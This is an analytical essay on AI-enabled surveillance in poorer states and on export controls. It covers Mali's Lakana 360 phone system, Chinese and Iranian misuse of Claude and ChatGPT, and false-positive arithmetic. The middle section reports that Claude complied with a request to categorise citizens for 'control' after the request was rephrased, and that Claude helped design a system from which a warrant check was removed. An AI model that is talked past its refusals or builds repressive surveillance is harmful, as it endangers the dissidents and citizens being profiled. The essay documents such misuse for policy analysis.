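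Travers thinks the government almost certainly used its camera network against the women. That is possible, but police had already arrested them, so nobody needed a camera to find them. Phone records would also reveal their movements and contacts more easily than street cameras could. Mnangagwa's boast may still have frightened other activists, whether or not it was true. One of the informants said that people who think they are being watched may ask why they should bother with politics.

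### Do the methods come home?

In some versions of the testing-ground claim, the tool eventually returns to the rich country. Writers made similar arguments about colonial methods long before AI surveillance. In *Discourse on Colonialism* (1950), the Martinican poet and politician Aimé Césaire argued that Nazism had applied to Europeans the methods that Europe had reserved for colonised people. He called this a boomerang effect. Hannah Arendt used the same image in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) and traced how racism and rule by unaccountable officials developed in the colonies and then threatened politics in Europe. Michel Foucault said more broadly in a 1976 lecture that colonial techniques of power had returned to shape Western institutions.

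Alfred McCoy's *Policing America's Empire* (2009) gives the most detailed example. The United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898 and soon faced an armed independence movement. The US army and colonial police, under few legal limits, used the information technology of the time, including telegraphs, photographs and card indexes, to keep files on Filipino leaders. Ralph Van Deman, an army officer who had run intelligence work in Manila, persuaded the War Department to create a military intelligence section in Washington in 1917. It spied on German Americans, socialists and trade unionists during the First World War. Van Deman continued to keep files on suspected subversives after he retired.

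McCoy can therefore name a person who carried the methods home and the institution that received them. But the technology itself had come from the United States, and in the Philippines American officials could combine it and use it with little interference from courts. American police had also been spying on anarchists and unions since the 1880s, so the US government might have built something similar during the war without Van Deman.

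The sociologist Julian Go addressed part of this objection in *The Imperial Origins of American Policing* (2020), which combines statistics on city police forces with historical research. He concluded that police reformers, many of them veterans of overseas campaigns, borrowed colonial military methods and justified them by likening racial minorities at home to colonial subjects.

In a more recent example, Ross McNutt, a US Air Force engineer, helped develop an aircraft camera system during the war in Iraq, then a lower-middle-income country. The system photographed a whole city so that analysts could trace vehicles back from the site of a bombing. McNutt later founded Persistent Surveillance Systems, which flew similar cameras over Baltimore in 2016 without the public's knowledge and again in 2020. A federal appeals court ruled against the programme in 2021. This is good evidence that the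 technology came back to the United States, since the same engineer worked on both systems. But the analysts followed people largely by eye, so the case offers little evidence about AI.

To link an AI product used by police in a richer country to earlier work in a lower-income one, investigators would need to trace a model or feature from one to the other, perhaps through shared code, a retrained model or a contract that cites the earlier work. Nobody has publicly done this, even in the better-documented cases, such as the Ethiopian data in Geedge's research code and the Israeli army's face recognition in the West Bank.

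The table grades each case by what the public evidence proves.

| Case | First trial | Supplier learning | Repression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris scans of returning Afghans | Proved for iris searches on this scale | Not proved; the agency changed its own design | No |
| Iris payments in Jordan | Proved for the payment ledger, not the scanner | Not proved | No |
| US military biometrics in Afghanistan | Not proved | Not proved | Feared under the Taliban, not proved |
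| CloudWalk in Zimbabwe | Not proved | Not proved; no record of a data transfer | Alleged, not proved |
| Aerial cameras in Iraq and Baltimore | Probable | Proved | Not proved |

CloudWalk's grade for supplier learning could change if researchers compared the company's progress on African faces with its competitors'. They could use data from NIST, which has since tested algorithms that CloudWalk submitted and publishes error rates for people from different parts of the world. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, and even a large improvement would not show that CloudWalk trained its algorithms on faces from Zimbabwe.

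## Language models and what poorer governments could adopt first

A language model is software trained on huge amounts of text to read, translate, summarise and write. A government can download one for free, without the ministry photographs that CloudWalk needed or the poles and cables that Huawei needed. There may be no export deal or foreign supplier, so newer AI doesn't have to reach poor states the way cameras and spyware did.

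Surveillance using language models has already reached at least one low-income country. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes a national phone-surveillance system with a built-in language model in Mali, which the World Bank has long classed as low-income. Most of the other documented users are in China or Iran, both upper-middle-income countries.

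### From a phone number to a dossier

Suppose a security service wants to know who is organising a teachers' strike. It starts with whatever it can collect, such as text messages, recorded calls, public posts and lists of who phoned whom.

Listeners and translators used to go through all the collected material before it could be used. Now speech software turns the calls into text, and a language model translates the material in batches and fills in the same fields for every item. One user in Anthropic's report gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and got back each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with confidence ratings.

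The service then has to work out which records belong to the same person. A teacher may appear in the phone company's files as a SIM card, in the civil registry as a fingerprint and in the tax office under a different spelling of her name. Ordinary database software can link records that share an identity number. Where they don't, a language model can compare names, addresses and employers to find records that probably match, which clerks once did by hand. It will sometimes merge the records of two strangers, especially where a few surnames are very common, as in Mali.

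Once the files are joined, the model can take over the analysts' job of ranking people by suspected disloyalty. This step is the least reliable because officers can check a translation against the original but have no list of truly disloyal citizens to check a score against. The score therefore largely reflects what they told the model to look for.

Finally, the model drafts the report in the format superiors expect, which saves desk officers time. Police still have to find, question and arrest people.

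### The documented cases

Most of the public evidence comes from AI companies that found the users among their own customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) described accounts, apparently from China, that were promoting a tool for monitoring social media. The users claimed the tool sent Chinese security services real-time reports on protests in the West, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT “Seem to Originate from China”*.

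That October, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) described two more projects. One was a social media "probe" to search for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The other would compare transport bookings with police records to warn officers when "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs were travelling. The users asked ChatGPT for plans and promotional text. OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese agency had used either tool.

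GoLaxy, a Chinese company with roots in a state research institute, profiles people to influence them. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) reports that Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents* published nearly 400 pages of the company's leaked files, which suggest that it ran propaganda campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The Record reported that GoLaxy built psychological profiles from social media posts and held dossiers on 2,000 American public figures. Its Taiwan database contains about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every resident, and detailed files on 170 politicians, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). Taiwan, Hong Kong and the United States are all high-income economies. GoLaxy denies any affiliation with a government agency,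 according to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025).

By 2026 Chinese police were using language models in their daily work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The operations also used Chinese models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, run locally. Anthropic found a municipal cyber police unit that used Claude to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports. A police academy student used Claude to sort ten private citizens into categories of "control", which included coercive questioning and close monitoring. Claude refused at first but complied after the student rephrased the request.

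These cases give conflicting evidence on how much labour AI saves. Anthropic reports that a Chinese religious affairs intelligence unit shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. The operations that OpenAI's user described still had hundreds of staff. This is probably because the work differs: compiling dossiers on foreign clergy is a desk job, while the "special operations" included putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives.

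The Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported in late 2025 that China's courts and prisons use AI too. It also found that Chinese state laboratories were building language models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, partly to help officials monitor what people say in them.

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units in Iran that it linked to paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other used Claude to build a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected the identities of social media users.

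The case in Anthropic's report that most resembles a supplier's field trial involves S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company. S2T, or someone working for it, was building a platform to sort social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf by location, group and attitude to the government. Anthropic stopped this work at the pilot stage. Many of the people whose posts the pilot used would have been in Iran or the rich Gulf monarchies, not in lower-income countries.

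Richer states also target people in poor countries. A user aligned with the Chinese government, who knew no Arabic, used Claude to message people in Syria, a low-income country, and try to recruit them as informants on Uyghur fighters there. Claude translated the replies as they arrived and checked the user's messages for mistakes in the local dialect.

| Operator | Income class of operator's country | People watched or profiled | Evidence of use |
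| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoLaxy, China | Upper-middle | People in Taiwan, Hong Kong and the United States | Apparent campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan |
| Users of OpenAI's models, China | Upper-middle | Uyghurs, critics, protesters abroad | Mixed; some tools may never have run |
| Police and state security, China | Upper-middle | Petitioners, religious groups, exiles | Daily use |
| Security units, Iran | Upper-middle | Iranians at home and abroad | In use |
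| S2T, Israel and Singapore | High | Social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Pilot |
| State intelligence service, Mali | Low | Users of all three mobile networks | Deployed; no documented arrest |

### Mali's phone-surveillance system

Mali's Lakana 360 system covers about 25 million SIM cards, roughly one for every inhabitant. Anthropic attributes its design to a single Claude subscriber who used Claude in place of a team of engineers. The subscriber was probably an independent consultant in Bamako who worked with the state intelligence service.

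Lakana 360 collects call records, text messages and voice traffic. It can recognise a person's voice after they change SIM cards, flag people who use encryption or VPNs, and infer secret meetings. Officers can set up watch lists tied to particular areas and look people up in the national biometric civil registry. They can also have a language model write an intelligence dossier on the user of any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the warrant check removed from the dossier component.

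Anthropic writes in its overview that Claude only designed the software, but one sentence in the detailed account suggests that Claude also generated dossiers. Anthropic stopped Claude's part in the design work when it banned the consultant's account, but the surveillance could continue because the finished system runs on other models on local machines.

No public evidence shows that a Lakana dossier led to anyone's arrest. Mali's government imprisons critics but often has easier ways to find them. In June 2026 the authorities jailed two journalists, Abdrahamane Keïta and Chahana Takiou, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *In Mali, 2 more journalists arrested under cybercrime law for criticizing authorities* (2026). Keïta had mentioned on television that insurgents controlled the city of Kidal.

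Mali may have been the first country to connect a dossier-writing language model to all its mobile networks, though China could have done so earlier without outsiders knowing. Even if Mali was first, the case doesn't fit the cycle that campaigners describe. A Malian consultant built the system for Mali's government, using a product that Anthropic sells around the world. Anthropic did learn from the case, but it used the lesson to detect similar misuse.

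All of this depends on Anthropic's report. Researchers at Citizen Lab have analysed it, but every case they discuss comes from the report itself, according to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), so their analysis is not independent confirmation.

Evidence about other lower-income governments is thin, partly because these cases come to light through Anthropic and OpenAI, which can see what their own customers type. A ministry that uses a downloaded model from the start never appears in their records. The Malian system would probably have stayed secret if the consultant had used a downloaded model.

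There is more evidence of propaganda. Anthropic found a campaign in Kenya that used Claude to polish batches of 50 posts supporting the government and attacking the opposition. The campaign was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition, but Anthropic could not identify who ran it. *Mali’s information war is increasingly being shaped by AI* (Africanews, 2026) reports that a study by the Timbuktu Institute, a think tank in Dakar, calls Mali an "open-air laboratory" for generative AI in information warfare. Propaganda is easier to start than surveillance because it doesn't require access to phone networks or state records.

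### Why a poor state might move early

Reading messages with a language model is cheap. Models process text in tokens, short pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. If 20 million adults each send 20 messages a day and each message is 30 tokens long, the total is:

20,000,000 × 20 × 30 = 12 billion tokens a day

Reading every message would cost $1,200 a day, or about $440,000 a year, at 10 cents per million tokens, a typical price for a small open model in 2025. That is less than half of what Uganda paid Hacking Team for spyware. The actual cost would be higher because models split text in many African languages into more tokens than the same text in English, and the government must also pay to collect the messages.

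Governments also don't need the most powerful models for surveillance. All the surveillance cases in Anthropic's report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the company's most powerful ones, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some users had moved to open-source models when the company's safeguards hindered them. The developer of an open model cannot take it back once a government has a copy.

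Bencherif argues that African states already have much of the data they would need, because they have collected tax, bank and communications records for decades with little legal restraint. Bencherif documents no government that has searched these records with a language model, but Mali's system is consistent with the argument. That system also shows that a legal safeguard may offer little protection when the agency it restrains controls the software.

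A government without its own engineers could hire a company to run the whole system from abroad, as Geedge does with internet filtering.

### What poor states lack

A poor state's files may not contain much. Most people in a low-income country farm or work informally, so tax and bank records cover few of them, and some local archives are still on paper. Phone records are the big exception, because nearly every adult uses a phone, even if it belongs to a relative. That may be why Mali's system starts with SIM cards.

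Even there, a government can use the model only on text it can collect, and a phone company cannot supply the text of WhatsApp messages. The Chinese user who looked for recruits in Syria instead extracted conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups. That method works for large groups that admit strangers, but it cannot capture a private conversation between two friends.

Power cuts are less of an obstacle for language models than they were for cameras. A camera network needs electricity at every pole, while a small language model can run in one server room with a generator. The model still has nothing to analyse if the phone masts lose power or an area has no signal.

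AI has also reduced the need for trained staff, as the lone consultant in Bamako shows, but maintaining the system still takes some expertise. Mobile operators change their equipment, databases fill up, and the one person who understands the code may eventually leave. A coding model can help the next engineer, but the agency needs someone who can tell when the model's answers are wrong.

Local languages are a bigger problem. Language models are trained on text, and there is little of it in Bambara, the most widely spoken language in Mali. Many people switch between Bambara and French or send voice messages, so transcription errors would end up in the dossiers. The Chinese state can pay laboratories to build models for Uyghur and Tibetan, but Mali would probably have to use whatever others release. Some of Lakana's other features work in any language. Call records show who spoke to whom, and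 voice recognition can identify a speaker.

Older methods may also be good enough. An informant in the teachers' union knows who called the strike and can explain a joke that a model would misread. If a government only wants to stop a march, it can cut off the internet. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 2024, nearly two-thirds of them in Myanmar, India and Pakistan, all lower-middle-income countries. But shutdowns cost businesses money and cut off much of the data that a surveillance system needs.

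Poorer governments are likely to first adopt tools that work on phone records, such as contact maps, location alerts and dossiers on known people. Reading everyone's messages is harder, because many are encrypted or in languages that the models handle badly. Predicting which unknown citizens will become opponents is harder still.

### Two hundred thousand suspects

To see what false alarms would cost a poorer state, imagine a country with 20 million adults, of whom 2,000 organise protests. A system scores everyone and is right 99 percent of the time for organisers and non-organisers alike:

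organisers flagged: 2,000 × 0.99 = 1,980

others flagged: 19,998,000 × 0.01 = 199,980

The list has about 202,000 names, and only about 1 percent of them are organisers. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the resulting problem the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". If the government sets a low threshold for suspicion, it harasses and angers innocent people, but if it sets a higher one, it misses real opponents.

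The next table compares the original system with two alternatives. One uses a stricter threshold, which identifies half the organisers and wrongly flags one in a thousand other people. The other, in the last row, adds a second system that checks everyone the first one flagged and is also right 99 percent of the time.

| System | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | Organisers' share of the list |
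| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1,980 | 199,980 | 1% |
| Stricter threshold | 1,000 | 20,000 | 5% |
| Second, independent check | 1,960 | 2,000 | 49% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. This seems too strong given the last row, where a good second check removes most of the false alarms. But the second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a language model rereads the same phone records and again mistakes a popular shopkeeper for an organiser, it adds nothing. An informant's report or a search of the shop would be an independent check, but both require people.

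The staff for a paper review are affordable. If an officer spends half an hour on each of the 202,000 files, the review takes about 100,000 hours, or about 56 officers working for a year. Scanning the country every month could require more than 600 officers, unless most of the names repeated from month to month. Sending police to question all these people would cost far more.

Anastasopoulos and Lian raise two other objections that don't depend on the arithmetic. People change their behaviour once they know what attracts attention, so a model trained on last year's protests relies on outdated signs. Officials also distort the data, hiding incidents when their superiors demand stability and inflating threats when their superiors demand vigilance. A 99 percent success rate is therefore an optimistic assumption about what a government could achieve.

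All of this assumes that the government wants an accurate list. A government that is content to frighten people may not care that most of the names are wrong, just as officials in Xinjiang did not. Bencherif argues that governments using mass surveillance rarely need to punish anyone, because people who know that the state can see them stay at home. The government could text a warning to all 202,000 people at almost no cost.

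This reply holds up to a point. The system flags 99 percent of organisers but only 1 percent of everyone else, so organising makes a person 99 times as likely to get a warning. That is a strong deterrent, even though nearly everyone who gets a warning is not an organiser. A much less accurate system would deter less, because staying out of politics would offer much less protection. If it flagged 60 percent of organisers and 20 percent of other people, about four million people would get warnings, and organising would only triple the risk.

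Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that fear can work for a while, but they call it a "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. People who pretend to be loyal hide their anger from the government, and the bluff fails when they see the system make mistakes. Iran installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, yet many kept defying it, and in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

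A government that uses an unreliable list to frighten people therefore needs enough force to control them if they stop being afraid. The authorities in Xinjiang had that force, but Mali's army is already losing ground to insurgents.

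## Export controls and their effects

A consultant in Bamako apparently built Mali's phone-surveillance system, so no foreign government had an obvious chance to stop it. But most surveillance tools come from foreign companies, whose governments can forbid the sale. Export controls require companies to get a licence before they send certain goods, software or technical help abroad.

### How a licence decision works

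An Italian company that wants to sell a telephone interception system to an interior ministry in a lower-income country first compares its product with a control list, which describes items by their technical features. If the product matches an entry, the company needs a licence. Otherwise it can usually export the product without one, unless a "catch-all" clause applies. According to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, these clauses require a licence for unlisted items likely to serve prohibited uses or reach prohibited buyers.

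Officials then consider the destination. An arms embargo may rule out the sale. Otherwise they ask who will operate the system and for what purpose. The buyer usually signs a statement promising, for example, to use the system only against serious crime and not to pass it on. Officials can compare that promise with the country's human rights record and with other governments' refusals of similar sales. They may approve the export, refuse it or attach conditions.

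The buyer named on an export license application may be a broker or reseller, which makes it harder to tell who will use the product. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) calls these opaque intermediaries a gap in current policy.

Checks after the sale are the weakest part of the process. EU countries had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff working on dual-use controls in 2024, and authorities carried out 1,353 compliance audits, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Both figures cover all dual-use goods, from nuclear equipment to toxins. The audits examine exporters rather than their foreign customers, and an interior ministry is unlikely to show its interception logs to a foreign official.

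### What the main regimes cover

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 governments that agree on common lists of military and dual-use items. It isn't legally binding, and each government makes its own licensing decisions. In 2013 the group added two kinds of surveillance tool to the lists, after journalists found that Arab governments had European and American equipment.

The first entry concerns "intrusion software", the Wassenaar group's term for spyware and similar programs. It covers the systems that create, deliver and control the spyware but not the copy on a victim's phone, because otherwise anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone might need an export licence. Security researchers objected that the entry could stop them from sharing details of software flaws with people who could fix them. Wassenaar members narrowed it in 2017, and the United States did not apply it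 until 2022.

The second entry, on network surveillance, covers only equipment that can work on a large operator's network, extract and index the data passing through, search it by personal details such as a name or phone number, and map the relationships of a person or group. It would probably cover Geedge's Cyber Narrator. It would not cover a device that only blocks websites or slows video calls, even though a government can use such a device for censorship.

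The EU went further in 2021 with a new dual-use regulation. Article 5 lets national authorities require a licence for unlisted "cyber-surveillance items" that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. Cassidy Levy Kent's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Cyber-Surveillance Exporters* explains that exporters must also investigate how the buyer will use the product and notify the authorities if they find such a risk. In its October 2024 guidelines, the Commission lists warning signs and expects companies to screen every end user, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported.

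The EU regulation defines a cyber-surveillance item as one specially designed for covert surveillance using data from information and telecommunication systems. The Commission's guidelines therefore exclude ordinary cameras that film people in public places. Facial recognition and deep packet inspection are not on the control list by name, though the regulation can cover them depending on their design, according to Livingston International's *The EU strengthens oversight of cyber-surveillance exports*. A company could argue that its face-matching software is designed to find missing children, or that a system of visible street cameras is not covert.

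The United States controls exports of certain items, including some for "crime control", but it mostly acts against surveillance suppliers by restricting them by name. Anyone who wants to send US-controlled goods or technology to an organisation on the Entity List needs a licence. By July 2024 the Commerce Department had added 103 organisations to the list for human rights reasons. Treasury sanctions are harsher, since they freeze the target's assets and forbid Americans from doing business with it.

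The Entity List restricts what a company can buy, so Hikvision, which has been on the list since 2019, can still sell cameras to any African government. The listing may make those cameras worse or more expensive by cutting off American chips, but Chinese manufacturers have found other suppliers and ways around the rules.

Israel does not belong to Wassenaar but applies its lists. An Israeli company needs one licence from the defence ministry to market a surveillance product abroad and another to export it. In November 2021 the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that the ministry had cut the number of countries eligible to buy cyber tools from 102 to 37. The ministry also began asking buyers to promise that they would use the tools only against terrorism and serious crime, and to accept that criticising a government did not count as either. The ministry that enforces these promises also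 has diplomatic interests. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Israel had used Pegasus licences to win support from foreign governments, including those of Mexico and Panama.

| Tool | Usual position under export controls |
| --- | --- |
| Systems for delivering and controlling spyware | On the Wassenaar and EU lists |
| Tools that get past a phone's lock to copy its data | On the Wassenaar and EU lists |
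| Systems that search internet traffic for named people | On the Wassenaar and EU lists |
| Equipment that only blocks or slows traffic | Usually unlisted |
| Facial recognition software | Unlisted, though the EU clause may apply |
| Ordinary street cameras | Unlisted and outside the EU clause |
| Software hosted in the cloud | Depends on the exporting country |
| Freely downloadable AI models | Generally exempt as published software |

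Export controls are hard to apply to cloud services because the customer may never receive a copy of the software. A police officer abroad can log in to a server in Europe, run a search and see only the results. WorldECR (2025) reported that SIPRI researchers found governments disagree about whether this counts as an export. The United States has generally treated this kind of access as a service, so no licence is needed unless another rule applies, such as sanctions on the customer.

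Downloadable language models are even harder to control. American and European rules generally exempt software that anyone can obtain without restriction, and once a developer has published a model, officials have no individual sale to block. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled the most powerful models that companies keep private, but not published ones. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule and formally cancelled it in November 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

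The November rule regulates a kind of cloud service by restricting chip exports to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule is meant to stop those companies from training advanced models, so it would not affect a police force running a small model on its own server.

### The position in late 2026

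EU governments received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations in 2024, the latest year with figures. They issued 293 licences and refused 13, or about 4 percent of the decisions. In 2023 they issued 330 and refused 20, or nearly 6 percent.

The low refusal rate may understate how many sales the controls prevent, because a company that expects a refusal may never apply. But the types of product in the applications suggest that the clause for unlisted items has had little effect. Of the 320 applications, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems, 46 for communication-monitoring software and 18 for intrusion software. The other 23 covered everything else, including any facial recognition. Il Sole 24 Ore noted that there were no applications for forensic tools, which is surprising because the Swedish company MSAB sells phone-extraction tools around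 the world. Perhaps authorities record those exports under another heading.

Outsiders cannot tell which tools went where. The Commission asks governments to report technologies and destinations separately, and told Human Rights Watch that combined figures could reveal commercial secrets because so few companies export these items, according to Quartz (2026). Researchers for Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) sent freedom of information requests to all 27 member states. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain refused to release their data, according to Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns*.

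The answers received showed that at least six EU countries had sold surveillance technology to more than two dozen countries with documented records of abuse, according to The Star's *Europe exports spyware to human rights abusers, watchdog says* (2026). Human Rights Watch highlights exports from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda, long a low-income country. The records confirm the exports but don't show that police used those products against the opposition.

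Under the 2021 regulation, officials must consider a destination's human rights record but need not refuse a sale because of it. Human Rights Watch wants stricter duties for exporters, and it wants licence figures to name the exporter, the end user and the destination. The Commission was due to begin evaluating the regulation by September 2026 and has not yet published any conclusions.

The US government seems to have dropped its most relevant proposal on AI surveillance exports. In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the Commerce Department office that runs export licensing, proposed requiring a licence to export facial recognition systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning. Software that unlocks a phone or a car would have stayed exempt. The requirement would have applied to most countries that are not close US allies, so it could have covered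 sales to police in Kenya and Uganda.

The proposal would also have required American companies to get a licence before sending any item on the main control list to police, prisons or other security bodies in countries under a US arms embargo or listed as sponsors of terrorism. Myanmar and Zimbabwe were in that group, but most lower-income countries were not. The bureau planned to refuse sales that posed an unacceptable risk of human rights abuses while allowing those needed for public health and safety.

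In a 2020 consultation, exporters argued that a list of controlled products would soon be out of date and would restrict harmless uses. Many preferred controls on particular buyers. The 2024 proposal included both kinds of control. The bureau expected it to result in fewer than 200 licence applications, so the administrative burden looks small.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had not issued a final rule by February 2026. The Commerce Department's 2025 agenda lists a proposal on crime-control items as withdrawn, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*. This may be the facial recognition proposal, but the entry is too brief to be certain. If a later government revived the plan, the part about police buyers would have a smaller reach because the bureau removed Cambodia, a lower-middle-income country, from its list of embargoed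 destinations in February 2026 (Thompson Hine, *BIS Amends the EAR to Remove Arms Embargo Designation on Cambodia*, 2026).

The United States has also become more hesitant to blacklist companies. By June 2026, officials from several agencies had approved adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List, including the AI developer DeepSeek. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. At the end of 2025, the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people it had linked to Intellexa, the group behind Predator spyware, according to *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on 'Predator' Spyware* (Insurance Journal, 2026). A US official told Reuters that the three had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa, whose main companies remained under sanctions.

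Britain and France have tried a voluntary approach through the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks on commercial hacking tools that began in 2024. Under its 2025 code, which 27 countries have signed, governments should control exports and use such tools responsibly. On 11 November 2026, 14 governments, including the United States, endorsed guidelines for companies, with no penalties for ignoring them. Under these guidelines, suppliers should vet customers and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse, according to Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*.

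Campaigners had asked for more, including a mandatory "kill switch" that would let a supplier disable spyware after a customer misused it. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, said nobody has a clear way to track how governments carry out their promises (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). The guidelines may help an official who already wants to refuse a licence, but they give a reluctant government little reason to change.

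### NSO, Intellexa and Sandvine

The United States put NSO Group and Candiru on the Entity List in November 2021 for supplying spyware to foreign governments (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List*, 2021). That month the rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on about $500 million of debt. In 2022 NSO's chief executive stepped down, the company cut about 100 jobs, and the American defence contractor L3Harris dropped plans to buy its technology after the White House objected.

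The listing probably contributed to these problems, but it was not the only cause. Apple sued NSO in the same month, Israel reportedly shortened its list of approved countries, and investors had been reading about Pegasus scandals since July. NSO was also heavily in debt before the listing.

Governments kept using Pegasus. Amnesty International found traces of an attack on an Indian journalist's phone in August 2023, and Access Now documented targets in Jordan until September of that year. The listing could not make the Indian or Jordanian authorities give up software they already had, and NSO could still sell to any buyer that Israel approved. A 2019 buyout valued NSO at about $1 billion. In 2025 a group of American investors took control of the company, reportedly investing tens of millions of dollars.

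NSO has since tried to get off the list and into the American market. According to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*, the company's latest transparency report omits how many customers it rejected, investigated or cut off over human rights abuses, although earlier reports gave such figures. The listing gave NSO a reason to present itself as responsible but apparently did not make the company more open.

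Intellexa's case is less encouraging. The United States added four Intellexa companies to the Entity List in 2023, according to HSToday's *Commerce Department Adds Four Entities to Entity List*, and sanctioned the group and its founder in 2024. The security company Recorded Future found that activity on the servers for Intellexa's Predator spyware then fell, but later recovered. In 2025, Recorded Future identified a probable customer in Mozambique, a low-income country. That summer, according to Amnesty International, someone used Predator to target a human rights lawyer in Pakistan. Sanctions may have disrupted Intellexa for some months, but they did not keep its spyware out of lower-income countries.

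Sandvine's case is the best evidence that putting a company on the US Entity List can change where it sells. The United States listed Sandvine in February 2024 because Egypt had used its equipment to block news sites and target political figures. Citizen Lab had linked Sandvine equipment to an attempt to put Predator spyware on the phone of Ahmed Eltantawy, an Egyptian politician who planned to run for president. In September 2024, Sandvine said it had left 32 non-democratic countries and would leave another 24. The Commerce Department removed it from the list that October, and the company later changed its name to AppLogic Networks.

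Sandvine was easier to pressure than NSO because it sold much of its equipment to telephone companies in democracies. Those customers could buy elsewhere and did not want a supplier on a US blacklist. An intelligence agency that buys from NSO to read its opponents' messages has less reason to care whether the company is blacklisted.

The timing limits how much credit the listing deserves for Sandvine's withdrawals. The company had already left Pakistan in 2023, perhaps because of bad publicity or fear of US action, and had cancelled a contract in Belarus in 2020 after Bloomberg reported that the government was using Sandvine equipment to block websites during protests. The Commerce Department also removed Sandvine from the list about five months before the company's deadline for leaving Egypt.

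It is also unclear what happened to internet users in most of the countries Sandvine left, and nobody appears to have published a country-by-country check. In Pakistan, Geedge replaced Sandvine. If other governments also found a replacement, the listing moved business to a new supplier without reducing surveillance.

### When a control stops a sale

An export control's effect depends mostly on the buyer's next-best option. Suppose a ministry would pay up to $10 million for spyware and an Israeli company offers it for $6 million. If Israel refuses the licence and another company sells an equally good product for $8 million, the ministry pays $2 million more and changes supplier. If the only alternative at $8 million fails on most modern phones, the ministry may value it at just $5 million and decline to buy it, in which case the control has prevented the purchase.

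Controls should therefore work best on the most advanced spyware, which few companies can make and which stops working without frequent updates. They should work least well on cameras, because buyers can choose from many similar products and Chinese suppliers charge low prices. The available cases broadly fit this pattern, but evidence on prices is limited because governments rarely publish what they pay.

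Export controls can matter even when they only delay a sale. In late 2014 Italy's economic development ministry halted Hacking Team's exports by requiring licences on human rights grounds. Leaked emails show that the company lobbied officials, and the ministry relented within weeks. In 2016 the ministry revoked the company's general licence and required it to apply separately for each sale outside Europe. Autocracies and weak democracies seem to buy more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, so a delay of several months might leave a government without the equipment during the protests it is most worried about.

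Companies can also avoid export controls by moving. SIPRI notes that producers of cyber-surveillance tools have shifted production between countries, and that most countries do not control these exports. An article in Lawfare, an American legal publication, questions how far governments can shape the open market for hacking tools without pushing it underground. That risk is greater for spyware, which a small team can develop in a rented office, than for a national camera network.

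*Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) concludes that controls and sanctions have produced significant results. Many of the benefits it lists are powers that governments gain, such as keeping records of sales or prosecuting companies that export without a licence. These powers are useful, but they are weaker evidence that fewer people end up under surveillance.

### China and the case for acting without it

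China is the largest exporter of AI surveillance technology and does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 2020 export control law is mainly meant to protect China's own security and interests. There is no public record of Beijing refusing a camera or internet-monitoring sale because the buyer might use it for repression. If Germany blocks the sale of a face-matching system to Uganda, Huawei can still offer one.

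Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement add items by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a new entry. In 2024 the European Commission proposed adding items to the EU's own list when disagreements delay the international groups. The EU could use that route to control facial recognition without Russia's agreement, though its controls would still not bind China.

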